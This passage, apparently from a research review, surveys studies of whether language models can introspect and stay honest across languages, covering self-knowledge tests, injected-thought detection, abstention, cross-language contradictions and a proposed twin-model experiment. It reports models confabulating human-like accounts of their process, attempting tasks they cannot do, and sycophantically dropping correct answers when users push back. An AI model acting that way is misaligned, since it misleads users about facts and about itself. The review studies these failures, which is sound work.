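Chen and Jumelet conclude that the gap between the measures arises mainly in high-resource languages, because the models have little knowledge to hide in other languages. The results for the smallest Gemma 3 support this, with a gap of 23 points in the highest-resource group and under 4 in the lowest. The results for the 27B version don't, since its gap was largest in the third group when measured in points and in the fourth when measured proportionally.

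However, the gap may have little to do with introspection. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate when asked than when measured directly, while Llama 3 8B fell from 79% on the direct measure to 57% when asked, so the gap depends heavily on how well a model handles the question format. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove self-knowledge either, because two measures that were each right on 80% of the pairs but wrong on different ones would agree on only 60%. Correlating the two measures pair by pair, within and between models, would make the study much more like the English test.

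### Whether the state causes the report

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* defines introspection as accurately reporting an internal state that helped cause the report, so a test doesn't require comparing the model with a similar one. Comşa and Shanahan applied this definition to two English conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then, describing its creative process, said it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had no means of doing so, and Comşa and Shanahan conclude that the description imitates human writers. A description in Japanese might differ only because Japanese writers describe their work differently.

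In the other conversation, the sampling temperature example, the model has to infer the setting from its own text. In a language the model knows poorly, it might not notice that the wording is odd. Its report would then be worse because it reads that language badly, even if its access to its own states were the same.

Lindsey's main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* bypasses visible text by adding a direction that represents a concept to the model's hidden states, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injected concepts and almost never reported one that wasn't there. A replication with an open Qwen model found that the answer depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. A translated test would therefore need several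 wordings in each language, or an effect of wording could look like an effect of language. No replication outside English appears to exist.

Asking about a state can also change it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 800 English conversations. After each response, they asked the model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They compared the rating with two probe measurements of the same state, one taken over the preceding response and one at the start of the model's answer to the question. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

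Where the rating and the probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards. Asking for the rating moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last response moved it just as much. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings have an internal cause. But a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state.

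Ratings in two languages could differ because asking the question changes the model's state differently in each language, even if the state was the same beforehand. A comparison between languages should therefore take probe readings both before and after the question.

### Admitting ignorance

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Let $H$ be the share of "yes" replies among questions the model gets right, and $F$ the share among those it gets wrong. The score uses $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function:

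$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

With $H$ at 60% and $F$ at 30%, $d'$ is 0.25 + 0.52, or about 0.78. A $d'$ of 0 means that the replies carry no information about which answers are right. The share of correct replies can be misleading. In Korean, 95% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were correct, but it got fewer than 2% of the answers right and its replies were nearly all "no". Its $d'$ was 0.26.

Park and colleagues then trained the models on English trivia, rewarding them for answering correctly and for correctly saying whether they knew the answer. They tested the models in three other languages without further training.

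| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Every score rose, but by only 0.06 to 0.28 outside English, compared with 0.73 in English. Some of the difference comes from using a different test for the other languages. On three further English tests, these two models gained between 0.27 and 0.90, so the change of test probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Accuracy in the other languages was also at most 11%, so there were few right answers to recognise. The training seems to transfer in part, but there was no second model as a control, so the models may only have learned to say no to questions about obscure topics.

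Models rarely choose to express uncertainty. *SWORD* (2026) had models judge 20,000 statements in eight fairly high-resource languages as true or false, with "Unsure" as an option. Two models chose "Unsure" less than once in 500 statements on average, so the differences in their results between languages came from wrong answers. Qwen3 models chose it more often, with no consistent bias towards any language. All instructions were in English.

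Models appear to do worse in low-resource languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), Aya-13B, an older model, used its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, and scored 0.613 in high-resource languages but 0.486 in low-resource ones. In a related test by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B correctly handled 31% of questions with false premises in English, 22% in Indonesian and under 1% in Lao. The 72B version reached 59%, 59% and 31%, which closed the gap with English for Indonesian but hardly narrowed it for Lao.

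Models also give inconsistent answers about which languages they can use. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five leading models to list these languages, wording the question 20 different ways in English. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. The researchers then set tasks in 203 languages and explicitly allowed the models to refuse. On most tasks, the models attempted more than 94% of the requests, and they produced wrong output far more often than they declined.

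### Contradictions between languages

A model that gives opposite answers to the same factual question in two languages misleads at least one of its users. If the question is one of opinion, opposite answers mean the model has no stable view to report. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%.

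These figures depend on how often a model answers yes. Grok answered yes to 6% to 17% of the questions, depending on the language. A model that answered at random with those rates would give the same answer in all four languages 61% of the time, so Grok's 83.3% is less impressive than it looks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 13%. The comparison also leaves out refusals, and Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

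### Yielding to a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and found that sycophancy rises sharply in low-resource ones. But a model that agrees with a false claim in such a language may lack the knowledge to recognize that the claim is false.

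Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated these cases in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked models 100 questions from each of two tests in six high-resource languages, then challenged the answers with replies such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?" The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models changed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

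| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 46 | 47 | 53 | 48 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 30 | 46 | 39 | 22 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 19 | 24 | 16 | 20 | 23 |

When challenged, Qwen changed its correct answers most often in English, its most accurate language. It got 70 questions right in English and 60 in Japanese, and it may have been surer of the 60. But even if all 60 were among the 70, and Qwen changed its English answers to all of the other ten, it would still have changed 58% of its English answers to the 60 shared questions. The Japanese challenges may have sounded milder, or Qwen may have been less responsive to challenges in Japanese. This pattern doesn't contradict Shah and Singh, because Pokharel and Agrawal tested no low-resource languages.

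Changing an answer sometimes corrected a mistake. When the first answer was wrong, 40% to 45% of changes led to the correct answer. The challenges never suggested an alternative, so the model had to choose the new answer itself.

In the same study, the share of right answers that the models changed fell by 13 to 33 percentage points when they were told to reason step by step, and by 16 to 34 points when they were told to translate the question into English and reason in English. Averaged over models and tests, the English instruction lowered the share by less than one point more, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning in English. Models told only to reason step by step may have used English anyway, which would hide a difference between languages.

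*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts cases in which a model agrees with a user in exactly one of six languages. This measures both contradiction and sycophancy, but it relies on a model judge to detect agreement. That can be hard, since *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that in several languages models obscure their corrections with affirmative phrases and indirect wording.

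### A test that would isolate language

None of these honesty tests shows whether a model can report on itself across languages. An experimenter could find out by having a model predict in one language how it will answer in another:

1. Take two near twins, A and B, and record their answers to multiple-choice questions in English and Swahili. Repeat each question and keep those that each model answers consistently.
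2. In a new conversation, quote a question in its original language and ask A which option it would choose. Write the instruction in English in one run and in Swahili in another, and accept only a letter as the reply.
3. Have A predict B's answers as well, and have B predict both its own and A's. For predictions about the other model, supply examples of that model's answers.

Let $m_{AB}$ be the share of A's predictions that match B's answers, and so on. The advantage of predicting oneself is

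$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(m_{AA} + m_{BB}) - (m_{AB} + m_{BA})\bigr]$$

If A correctly predicts 70% of its own answers and 62% of B's, while B correctly predicts 68% of its own and 64% of A's, $D$ is 6 points. If one twin is better at predicting both models by the same margin, that advantage cancels out of $D$. The table shows the values of $D$ expected under three explanations, using 6 points as an example.

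| Language of the prediction | Language of the answer | Shared internal signal | Language-bound report | Poor grasp of Swahili instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| English | Swahili | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Swahili | English | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A signal shared between languages, like the one that lets confidence probes partly transfer, should help A predict itself in any combination of languages, whereas a report tied to one language should help only when the two languages match. If $D$ is zero everywhere, as the English results of Song and colleagues suggest it might be, the experimenter learns nothing about language from the test. The experimenter could then train the models to predict answers in English, as in the experiment by Binder and colleagues that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, and check whether any advantage carries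 over to Swahili.

The most informative questions are those that A answers differently in the two languages. Suppose that when asked which river Baghdad lies on, A answers the Tigris in English but the Euphrates in Swahili. If it predicts its Swahili answer in English by merely answering the question again, it will predict the Tigris. To predict the Euphrates, it needs some information about how it behaves in Swahili.

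The twins should first make their predictions without written reasoning, since a trace would let either one work out the likely answer. The experimenter could then allow a trace and use a language prefix to switch it between English and Swahili, while keeping the question and instruction fixed. Any change in $D$ would come from the reasoning language.

Twin models, which differ only in their random starting values, can be hard to find. Among the models Song and colleagues tested, only OLMo-2 came in such versions, so an experimenter may have to train a pair of multilingual models.
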